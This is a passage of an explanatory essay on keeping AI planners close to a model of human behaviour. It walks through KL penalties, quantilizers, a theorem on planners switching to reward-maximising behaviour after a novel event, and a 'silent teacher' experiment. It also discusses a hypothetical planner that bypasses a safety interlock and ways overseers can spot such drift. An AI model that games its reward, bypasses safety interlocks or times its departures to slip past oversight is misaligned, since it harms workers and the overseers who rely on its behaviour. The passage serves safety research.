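At a distance of half a unit, the penalty is 12.5 nats with a variance of 0.01, nearly as much as for the shutdown, and 125 nats with a variance of 0.001. The hundredfold underestimate of the shutdown's probability adds only 4.6 nats. During training, the pull back towards μ is proportional to d/σ², so it grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The planner then has to copy the model's prediction even where that prediction is poor.

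Rudner and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots. They fixed the preferred actions to those of a policy that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the size of the training steps became enormous, and the planner's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

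In a second experiment, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch and open a door. All the human models had the same preferred actions, which succeed about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variances. With variances from neural networks, the planner's success rate peaked at 20% at most and then fell. It approached 100% with variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

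The networks' variances already had a floor of about 0.01, but this did not solve the problem because the planner needs a variance that rises in unfamiliar situations. Replacing the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which gives extreme actions more probability, made the failure less severe but did not remove it.

These experiments show that good actions existed in the unfamiliar situations and that the overconfident models penalised them too heavily. They don't measure a tail ratio, because nobody recorded what experts do in those situations. The quadratic penalty is specific to bell curves, so a model that chooses from a list of actions would not have exactly this problem. But it can also be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and emergencies are usually unfamiliar.

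### What staying close to people costs

The evidence from board games is more encouraging. Jacob and colleagues studied Diplomacy without negotiation, a game in which seven players move at the same time. Their program uses a KL penalty, with λ in the role of β. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the human model alone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it outperformed unregularised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

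Jacob and colleagues also ran games among a pool of eight programs, in which equal strength would give an average score of 14.3%. The regularised program scored 32.9%, an unregularised one 31.3% and the human model 7.9%. The gap between the first two is less than two standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that weak regularisation towards human play did not lower the score. That is plausible in a pool where some of the other programs also play like people.

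However, none of this measures how much excluding rare actions hurts the planner. Every version of the search chose from at most 30 likely actions, so even the version without a penalty couldn't play a move that the human model rated as nearly impossible.

Weakening the pull toward the human model can make the planner worse at predicting human moves. At the weakest setting that Jacob and colleagues tested, it predicted 52.4% of human moves in chess and 57.1% in Go, compared with 53.2% and 57.8% for the network alone.

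In other tasks, a strong pull toward the initial model can reduce performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with KL penalties of different strengths and counted how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with β = 0.3 scored 82.5%, slightly above the 79.7% of a rival method that rehearses stored solutions. On a task called MathIR, it scored 20.7%, while the rival method scored 81.6%. The initial model already produced varied solutions to PantryPlan, which probably made it a better model to stay close to on that task.

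### Whether training can reach a nearly impossible solution

A planner that learns by trial and error has to try an action before a reward can reinforce it. Researchers have studied this obstacle most closely in language models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They disagree about whether such training can find solutions that had almost no probability under the base model, the model before this training. These studies show how training finds rare actions, but not whether the small probabilities match human behaviour, because base models are not models of what people do in these problems.

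*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the problems that models could solve before and after training, allowing thousands of attempts at most problems. Out of about 3,400 problems, the trained model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model could. Every trained model tested lost more problems than it gained overall, although the trained models were more reliable on a single attempt.

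Their results also include rare solutions that became common. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the base model needed more than 1,000 attempts per puzzle to solve half of them. An earlier version of ProRL solved 88% at the first attempt. It had been trained on puzzles from the same collection, and Wu and colleagues suggest that such gains may come partly from learning the required answer format.

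The losses do not follow from the KL formula. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct answer could not fall on any problem if training found the exact optimum under a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Real training works from limited samples, and a change to the network that helps with one problem can hurt another. Wu and colleagues leave the cause open because they compared complete training recipes rather than varying one component at a time.

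Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the rarest solutions get no help. A common training method makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt the score

(r − average r) / (spread of r)

where r is the attempt's reward and the average and spread are those of its group. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If every attempt fails, every score is zero, and the reward teaches the network nothing about that problem.

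The number of groups that contain a success may therefore determine what the agent learns. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold in an artificial world where an agent had to learn to switch after its own failures. Training strengthened the agent's old habit when too few groups contained a success, but above the threshold the agent learned to switch and did so across different rules. The paper covers one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, and its formula did not predict results far from the settings it was fitted to.

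The same count shows how an underestimate could affect a planner on the production line. Suppose the planner starts as a copy of the human model and trains on 10,000 groups of eight attempts, in situations where only a shutdown succeeds. If the model gave shutdowns their true probability of 1 in 10,000, the planner would be expected to try about eight. At the model's estimate of 1 in a million, the expected number is 0.08, so the planner will most likely never try one.

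Several critics have trained models to solve problems that their base models could not, but most of them supplied extra help:

- *Partial credit.* *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took programming tasks with no successful attempts and first rewarded the share of tests that an answer passed. After the switch to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped, ending near 100%.
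- *Worked examples.* Cai and colleagues gave models teacher solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training changed it by −0.5.
- *A different objective.* The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor the usual method solved, with solutions to which the base model gave very low probability.

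*KARL* (2026) found that a trained search agent's best result in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in sixteen. This is weak evidence about the tail, because a solution that fails to appear in sixteen attempts can still have a probability of several per cent. By contrast, the models in *Select and Improve* (2026) learned to chain skills together on harder problems only if their earlier training had included some chained examples. Without these examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had each separate skill.

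Claims that a base model "cannot" solve a problem also need care. By the rule of three, a run of 8,192 failures shows only that the probability of success is below about 3.7 in 10,000. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce such a run 44% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used sampling settings that removed the least likely words at each step, so a solution that needed one of those words could never appear.

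### When carrying on is the dangerous choice

Designers may accept losing some good actions to make a program more predictable. Jacob and colleagues found that two Diplomacy programs trained by reinforcement learning matched human moves only 29.1% and 37.8% of the time, which makes such programs hard to cooperate with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which studies the cooperative card game Hanabi, keeps the original human model as the anchor throughout training so that the program doesn't drift from human conventions. In such a game, a partner that people understand may well be more useful than one that occasionally finds a brilliant move.

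This is a good argument for barring actions that really are rare, such as move 37, at least where the ordinary alternative is safe. It does not apply to an action that people would take in the same situation. Operators expect the line to stop when there is smoke, so a planner that keeps it running is less predictable to them as well as less safe.

The loss can be large even though the situation is rare. Suppose running the line through smoke always destroys a motor and halts production for a week, while a shutdown halts it for an hour. With smoke after every 8,000 minutes of running, a line that is never shut down in time will stand idle 56% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a line that always is.

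The quantilizer's guarantee allows a planner to always carry on through smoke. Operators carry on 20% of the time, so a planner that always does causes five times their expected harm. With q = 0.01, the guarantee allows up to a hundred times their expected harm, even if the human model is perfect.

KL divergence is just as uninformative when the human model does not account for the smoke. A planner that always carries on is 1.6 nats away from the operators in that situation but only 0.0001 nats away from the human model. Tightening the KL budget as a precaution would make the planner even more likely to keep the line running.

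## When the model overestimates: strange actions the planner can afford

An underestimate does harm only when the planner needs that particular action. Overestimates are harder to contain because the planner compares all the available actions and can choose any strange one with a high reward and an overestimated probability.

### How search picks out the errors

Suppose the production line's software also accepts 10,000 bizarre commands, such as opening and closing the guards in time with the belt. Operators would issue each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The human model gets 9,990 of these probabilities right but gives each of the other ten commands a probability of 10⁻⁵. A fault in the reward makes every bizarre command score 0.7 more than carrying on. With β = 0.08, the KL penalty's exponential factor for this advantage is about 6,300. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same exponential factor to explain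 reward hacking in image generators. If the planner used the true human policy, it would issue a bizarre command 6% of the time. With the human model it does so 41% of the time, and the ten overrated commands account for 37 of the 41 percentage points.

The usual tests would not reveal the problem. The ten errors add only 0.0001 nats to the average loss, and a tester who checked 100 of the commands at random would have a 90% chance of missing all ten. The planner is very likely to find them, because it starts from the model's probabilities, and the ten commands account for 91% of the probability the model assigns to bizarre commands.

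An overestimate can also make up for a lower reward. At this β, overestimating a command's probability ten-thousandfold has the same effect as adding β ln 10,000, or 0.74, to its reward. The planner is therefore as likely to choose an overestimated command with a reward of 0.3 as a correctly estimated one with a reward of 1.04.

Errors don't have to be this extreme or this rare. Suppose all the bizarre commands have the same true probability and the same reward, and that the errors in ln p̂ follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The planner favours each command in proportion to its error, so the average log tail ratio of the commands it issues is σ². If a typical error is a factor of ten, σ is 2.3 and σ² is 5.3, so the model has overestimated the probability of the typical command the planner issues by a factor of 200.

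The largest error also grows with the number of actions. With the same bell curve, it would be about 7,000-fold among 10,000 actions and 70,000-fold among a million. A planner that writes text or code chooses among far more than a million possible actions.

A weak search can hide such errors for years, as it did in machine translation. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds the translation to which the model gives the highest probability. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, and for 51.8% of them the most probable translation was empty. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation. The program worked well only because beam search often missed the most probable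 translation, as it did for 57.7% of the sentences.

When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the original's length, the exact search often returned ones just over that limit, which the model also overrated. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) extended the exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, and *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable outputs of the LLaMA models were still often empty.

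These results show that a stronger search can make a harmless-looking model harmful without any change to the model. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy program had some protection from this because it considered at most 30 likely actions, but a planner with a better search would lose that protection. The results do not prove that the translation models greatly overestimated the probability of an empty output. A long sentence has so many acceptable translations that each has a tiny probability, so if translators left one sentence in a million blank, the blank could really be the most probable single output.

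### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues prove that a planner can exploit even their idealised Bayesian imitator, so better training may not solve the problem. The imitator gives each computable hypothesis about the people a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. It then updates the weights based on what people do.

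Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Let U be the reward function for the planner's whole run, h everything that has happened so far, and p̂(h) the probability the imitator would have given to h in advance. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best expected reward still achievable, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

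KL(π‖p̂) < (K(U) + K(E) + K(v · p̂(h)) + d) · ln 2

The divergence covers all the planner's remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest. The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code and doesn't depend on the event or the length of the run. (The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which in nats gives a looser bound than the proof supports.) Once something new and easily described has happened, a nearly optimal plan has a limited total divergence from the human model, however long it runs and however well the people behaved.

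The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin. If one hypothesis is that operators follow the manual, its twin is that they follow the manual until 2030 and then do whatever maximises the reward. The twin's program is the original's plus a description of the event that triggers the switch, a description of the reward and a procedure for finding a good policy. If these additions take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. As with the variants described earlier, no record from before 2030 can change this ratio.

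When 2030 arrives, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict the reward-maximising policy π. For every possible sequence of actions, therefore,

p̂(sequence) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(sequence)

The log ratio of π to p̂ is then at most Δ · ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence. With Δ = 20, the planner could switch to the reward-maximising policy while keeping the KL divergence below 14 nats.

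The inequality also affects quantilizers, because it holds for every sequence and not only on average. A quantilizer that chose among whole courses of action with q = 2^−20 would earn at least as much reward as π. With q = 0.01, it could follow π every time only if Δ were below 7 bits.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of training affects the bound only in that simple events gradually stop being new. The paper's Proposition 2 states that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time.

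A clock supplies all the new events the proof needs. The arrival of step 1,000,000, for example, is a new event, and its description is short because the number is round. On the production line, that step comes after 1.9 years. There are always more such numbers ahead, but the next very simple one may lie far beyond the planner's lifetime, which weakens the proposition in practice. Cohen and colleagues also give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

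A planner without time pressure can wait for the event. Until it happens, the planner copies the human model, which uses none of its budget, so the whole budget is left for afterwards.

It is less clear how small the bound is in practice. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. But even 100 characters of ordinary code take 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a planner with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats will fail. It is more worrying for budgets that grow with time. If designers allowed 0.01 nats per decision, the production line's planner would accumulate a budget of 555 nats in 39 days.

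The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if a nearly maximal reward means a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work on faulty rewards. No computer can run the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they have roughly the same bias towards short programs as the ideal imitator, but they don't assume he is right. The pessimistic imitator they propose instead would be less open-minded than the ideal one.

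### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation and also served as the human model for an agent that played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

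The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and could decide how much to use on each token. Cohen and colleagues raised the budget gradually over the first half of training. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student is silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which is worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many more of them fit into a conversation, and their rewards add up to more than a few higher ones would. These agents also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for still more replies. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for agents to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but they still used nearly all of it to move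 the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older chatbot, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named agent won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
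| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

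An agent that always behaves in a certain way can stay within 10 nats of its human model only if the model gives that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people behind the training data, which would mean that Mixtral overestimated the probability of this rare behaviour.

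The inference is reasonable, but nobody counted silent teachers in the training data. Text from the web may well include blank templates and damaged transcripts with nothing after the speakers' names. The figure also applies only to an agent that is always silent. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can be silent in half of its conversations if the human model gives silence a probability of at least 1 in 2 billion.

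So a perfect human model might not have prevented the result. If real teachers fell silent in 1 conversation in 2 billion and the model matched that rate exactly, a budget of 10 nats would still allow silence in half of all conversations. The experiment therefore combines a likely overestimate with a budget that is large for a single conversation. Repeating the experiment with simulated teachers whose true probabilities are known, as LeBrun and colleagues did with sentences, could separate the two effects.

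Cohen and colleagues consider both Mixtral and the training method too weak to produce the failure in the theorem. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple. They regard the experiment as evidence for the rest of the argument, that a planner can seek out simple behaviour that its human model has not ruled out. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, since the teacher would probably just seem condescending.

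### A high first price and cheap repetition

In the transcripts, the agent uses most of its budget in the first few responses, after which silence uses almost none. This is possible because language models assign a high probability to repetition continuing. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured how likely a model was to produce a sentence that had already appeared several times in its input. After ten repeats, the probability had risen significantly in every model tested, including a series ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. A single repeated token was enough to start the effect.

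As an invented example, suppose the human model gives a teacher's first silence a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1, the third 0.5, and every later one 0.95. If an agent stays silent for 30 turns, its divergence from the human model is 6.9 nats for the first turn, 2.3 for the second, 0.7 for the third, and 0.05 for each of the remaining 27, a total of 11.3. If the probability stayed at 0.001, the total would be 207 nats.

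*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more strongly when repeated, while strings of random tokens do so less. A planner with a limited budget therefore has two reasons to prefer something plain, such as silence, to gibberish: the first instance uses less of the budget, and the amount used by each repeat falls faster. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback for models that are uncertain about the next token, and a model is likely to be uncertain in a conversation unlike any it has seen. It also reports that smaller models use this fallback more often, so the effect may be weaker in the largest current models.

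It still happens, at least in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output and counted how often the model repeated it over the next 20 seconds. In both models tested, more insertions led to more repeats.

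A human model of the production line could have the same weakness if it takes the recent log as input. The first bypass incurs a penalty of 11.5 nats. Once that bypass is in the log, the model may predict another, in which case the planner can keep bypassing the interlock with little further penalty. It is hard to say whether this is an error, because real operators who had bypassed an interlock once might also leave it bypassed, and the records contain no example.

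Overseers can look for this pattern by plotting the divergence at each step. A few steps with high divergence at the start, followed by a long stretch of monotonous behaviour with low divergence and high reward, would be suspicious. The average is much less informative, because 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token.

Ordinary training also produces a large early divergence from the original model, so such divergence doesn't prove failure. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests differ from the same models without that training mainly in the first few tokens of a response. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), once a refusal has begun, the model continues it because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

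*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found something similar in models that had learned to solve mathematics problems by trial and error. The trained model's predictions were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of token positions under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The differences were largest near the start of a response. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, they progressively recovered the gain in performance. A planner can therefore make a whole response better or worse with a few well-placed choices. The team calculated most of these figures after removing the least likely tokens, so they don't show how often training raises the probability of very unlikely ones.

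The behaviour that follows the largest departures from the human model is a better guide. In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimiser searches for the largest effect within a small permitted distance. The reader suggested judging behaviour at several scales, since a transcript can look normal token by token and still have a very odd summary. This has not been tested on the silent teacher, but a summary such as "the teacher never spoke" would be hard to miss.

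### Evidence from newer models

Replications of the silent-teacher experiment on newer models are hard to find. Recent studies have instead tested whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking in general, with mixed results.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a judge built from another language model, then had a stronger judge assess the results. With KL penalties of β between 0.001 and 0.1, the trained models hacked the reward in much the same way as they did without a penalty. However, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty gave much better results than no penalty when the reward had ordinary imperfections. Neither study measured how likely people would be to write the hacked responses, so overestimates of that likelihood may or may not have contributed to the failures.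 Occasional enormous errors in the reward are a separate cause of failure, because a large enough error can outweigh even a correct penalty.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains what a small divergence can guarantee. If H is the set of hacked responses, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

π(H) ≤ p̂(H) + √(KL(π‖p̂)/2)

Hacks are guaranteed to stay rare only if the reference model gives them low probability and the divergence is small. The second term of the inequality is the square root of half the divergence. At 10 nats it is 2.2, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the inequality sets no limit. To keep the term below one percentage point, the divergence must be below 0.0002 nats.

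Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for very rare actions. With a budget of 0.06 nats, it limits the probability of the bypass to 17%, whereas the exact calculation earlier limited it to 1%. But the exact calculation is tighter because it makes fuller use of the model's estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times too high.

Keeping a planner close to the reference can also preserve bad behaviour that training would have reduced. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made the model hack less than its base model did. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the planner close to the base model's mix of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

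KL divergence penalises a planner for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference but, as *ARMOR* (2026) points out, adds no penalty for abandoning most of what the reference would do. The silent teacher gave up nearly everything a teacher might say, and its penalty depended only on how unlikely silence was under the reference.

In much of current practice, the anchor is too weak for errors in small probabilities to matter. ARMOR gives the β used for DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, as 0.001. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty applies to the whole response, a response with a probability of one in a billion incurs a penalty of 0.02. Overestimating that probability ten-thousandfold would lower the penalty to 0.01, and both are small compared with the reward a planner could gain. DAPO, one of the training methods in *Sparse but Critical*, has no KL penalty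 at all. Overestimates matter when designers set the penalty high enough to stop a planner from taking actions that people almost never take, because it then permits only the strange actions whose probability the model has overestimated.

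## Plans of many steps

An eight-hour shift on the production line contains 480 decisions, one per minute. Most of the work is routine, so suppose the operators' action in a typical minute has probability 0.9. The exact sequence of actions in a shift then has probability of about 0.9^480, or 10⁻²². This makes an ordinary shift's sequence far less probable than a single bypass. Designers who want to limit a planner to sufficiently probable actions therefore have to decide first whether an "action" means one step or a whole plan.

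### Thresholds on plans and on steps

A support threshold of 10⁻⁵ on whole plans would forbid this routine work after 109 minutes. Designers could lower the threshold to 10⁻²³ to allow a full shift. But that would also allow an hour-long plan that includes a bypass, because such a plan has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ even under the true policy.

A threshold on single steps can allow a strange plan made of ordinary steps. Suppose the planner can also defeat the interlock in five steps, including silencing an alarm and switching a sensor to test mode. Operators take each step with a probability of 1 in 40, given the steps before it, so they complete the series about once in 100 million opportunities, which is as rare as the one-step bypass. With a perfect human model, a step threshold of 10⁻⁵ blocks the one-step bypass but allows all five steps.

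A quantilizer that chooses each step separately has the same weakness, because the caps on its steps multiply. Over n steps, it can raise a plan's probability by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.01 and a reward that ranks each of the five steps first, it defeats the interlock every time. A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans with the same q could do so at most once in a million. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and multiplying caps are one way that can happen. To keep the factor for a whole shift down to 100, designers would need a q of about 0.99 at each step, which hardly differs from imitation.

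If the decisions are separate and each has its own hidden cost, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the human model's, both for each decision and in total. When harm depends on a combination of steps, the factors of 1/q can multiply.

Carey handles tasks with many steps by treating each whole policy as a single action. In his experiments, he ranked recorded human episodes by reward and trained a network on the best fraction q. This needs a lot of data. Of his 3,835 episodes for a simulated hopping robot, q = 0.01 leaves about 38 to learn from. The resulting quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation, but Carey warns that an approximate quantilizer may fall short of the theoretical guarantee.

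### How errors multiply and when they cancel

The human model's probability for a plan is the product of its probabilities for the steps, so the log tail ratios add up:

ln(p̂(plan)/p(plan)) = Σ ln(p̂(a_t | h_t)/p(a_t | h_t))

Here a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that happened before it. If the model overestimates the probability of every step by 5%, it overestimates the probability of a 200-step plan by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A tester would probably overlook a 5% error in a single step. But a planner that always follows this plan is 9.8 nats further from people than from the human model, which is nearly the whole of the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment.

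Such an error cannot affect a routine plan. No probability estimate can exceed 1, so a step whose probability the model overestimates by 5% has a true probability of at most 1/1.05. People therefore follow the whole plan at most once in 17,000 times.

Errors largely cancel if they are independent and equally likely to go either way. With typical errors of 5% per step, the total log error over 200 steps is about 0.05 × √200, or 0.7, a factor of two. A planner that compares many such plans will favour the overestimated ones, but only slightly. By the σ² rule used for the bizarre commands, the average log tail ratio of the plans it chooses is 0.5, a factor of 1.6.

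Errors are dangerous when they share a cause across steps. A model trained on logs from a busy season might overestimate the probability of running the belt fast, and repeat that error for every minute of the plan. Smoothing is another shared cause of error when a plan is made of implausible steps.

Large errors can also cancel between steps. Suppose operators switch the line to manual control once in 10,000 decisions and then run a test cycle half the time. The model estimates 1 in 100 for the switch and 1 in 200 for the test cycle. Its probability for the complete plan is correct, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a constraint on whole plans works as intended. But a threshold applied to each step, set just above 1 in 200, would allow the switch and bar the test cycle. The cancellation also fails if the planner's goal requires only manual control, since the planner can stop after the first step, whose probability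 the model overestimates a hundredfold.

### Budgets per step and per episode

The KL divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Cohen and colleagues note, so a fixed limit per step allows a larger total in a longer task. The table compares a limit of 0.06 nats on each decision with a limit of 0.06 nats on the whole task. The last two columns give the highest chance of at least one bypass, using the human model's estimate of 10⁻⁵ per decision.

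| Length of task | Total divergence under the per-decision limit | Bypass, 0.06 nats per decision | Bypass, 0.06 nats in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0.06 nats | 1% | 1% |
| One hour | 3.6 nats | 45% | 2% |
| One shift | 29 nats | 99% | 4% |
| One week | 605 nats | Almost 100% | 21% |

A planner that simply copied the human model would already have a 10% chance of a bypass during the week, so the figure of 21% is about double that baseline.

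Cohen and colleagues interpret these totals as evidence about whether the planner or the human model chose a series of actions. If the planner chose them, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the actions give an observer that it did. A single decision with a divergence of 0.06 nats multiplies the odds that the planner was choosing by about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. A shift with a divergence of 29 nats typically multiplies them by a few trillion. Overseers who approve one decision at a time can therefore miss a departure that would be obvious from the full log.

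A total budget has a different weakness, because the planner can use all of it at once. With 12 nats for the shift, it could bypass the interlock with certainty at any moment it chose, whereas the per-decision limit would hold the chance at that moment to 1%. It needs less if the timing doesn't matter. A bypass at some point in the shift has a probability of about 0.005 under the model, so guaranteeing one takes −ln 0.005, or 5.3 nats. Guaranteeing one during the week takes 2.3 nats.

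Designers must also decide when an episode ends. Cohen and colleagues treat the planner's whole lifetime as one episode. If the budget instead refills every shift, a planner on a line that never stops receives three budgets a day, and its total budget again grows with time.

### What counts as one action

The way designers describe actions can matter as much as the model's estimates. Suppose the planner can carry out the bypass through 1,000 different command sequences, and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻⁸. A support threshold of 10⁻⁶ bars every sequence, but it would allow the bypass if the designers listed it as one action with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Listing the sequences separately makes the threshold safer here, but doing the same for a legitimate procedure with many variants would bar that procedure too.

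Splitting doesn't change what a quantilizer may do if all the variants earn the same reward, because their caps add up to the original cap. Its effect on KL divergence depends on how the planner uses the variants:

KL over variants = KL over groups + average KL within groups

If the planner chooses among the 1,000 sequences in the same proportions as the model, the last term is zero and splitting has no effect. If it always uses the same sequence, each bypass adds another ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

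Grouping actions by outcome restores the total probability that was split among them. Designers could treat "the interlock is off at the end of the plan" as one action, however the planner brings it about. But a group that is too broad hides dangerous actions among ordinary ones. Operators may open a guard once in 100 decisions to clean the machine. If designers put every way of opening the guard in one group, the planner can always choose the one that leaves the interlock off, and the constraint treats it like any other opening. To choose safe groups, designers need to know which differences between actions matter. This weakens one of the quantilizer's main attractions, that its guarantee holds even if designers don't know which actions cause the hidden harm.

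*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) groups situations instead of plans. Its agent finds separate sets of situations, each of which supplies the reward for one policy, then samples a situation at random and follows the policy whose set contains it. If a policy earns reward in many situations, the reward is very unlikely to be wrong in all of them. However, the paper describes the method as impractical because it needs so much data, memory and computation.

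Continuous actions make the problem worse. If operators can set the belt to any speed between 40 and 60 metres a minute, the probability of any exact speed is zero. Carey points out that a planner that always picks one exact action then has no guarantee against hidden harm, which could come entirely from that action. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, adds that the same applies to planners that maximise a mixture of reward and log-probability, because they also tend to settle on one action. A quantilizer avoids the problem by sampling from a range of speeds.

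Rounding gives each speed a positive probability, but the guarantee then depends on the size of the rounding step. Suppose the operators use all speeds equally often. With steps of 0.1 there are about 200 speeds, so a planner that always chooses one of them can do at most about 200 times the operators' expected harm. With steps of 0.001, the limit for the same planner and belt is about 20,000 times.

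The coarser figure is right if speeds within 0.1 of each other are about equally harmful, which is plausible for most machinery. It could be badly wrong if the machine shakes itself apart at one precise speed. Setting a threshold on probability density instead would still require choosing a unit, because the same density is 0.05 per metre a minute and 0.0005 per centimetre a minute. The tail ratio does not depend on the unit, since p̂ and p change by the same factor.

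### Drift into unfamiliar situations

A plan can also lead to situations that people never met, for which the human model has no records. This can happen even to a program that only imitates. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple account. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step task. For small εH, the expected loss is about εH²/2 steps. An imitator that errs once in 10,000 minutes would lose about 11 minutes of a single shift on average. Over a task ten times as long, it would lose about 16 hours, nearly 90 times as much.

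Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations an imitator needs can be independent of the length of the task. The result applies to training with the logarithmic loss. It requires that the total reward has a fixed range, and that the model class is simple enough and includes the expert's exact policy. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. They also showed that quadratic growth can return when the expert acts partly at random, as people do, and the total reward grows with the length of the task. Growth can still be linear if an expert could recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

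The assumption that the model class can represent the human policy exactly is a strong one, and the softmax bottleneck is one reason to doubt that it holds for language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models for which it fails, and finds that training with the logarithmic loss may then amplify errors over a sequence. A learner with unlimited computing power could avoid this amplification, but efficient algorithms can only partly reduce it.

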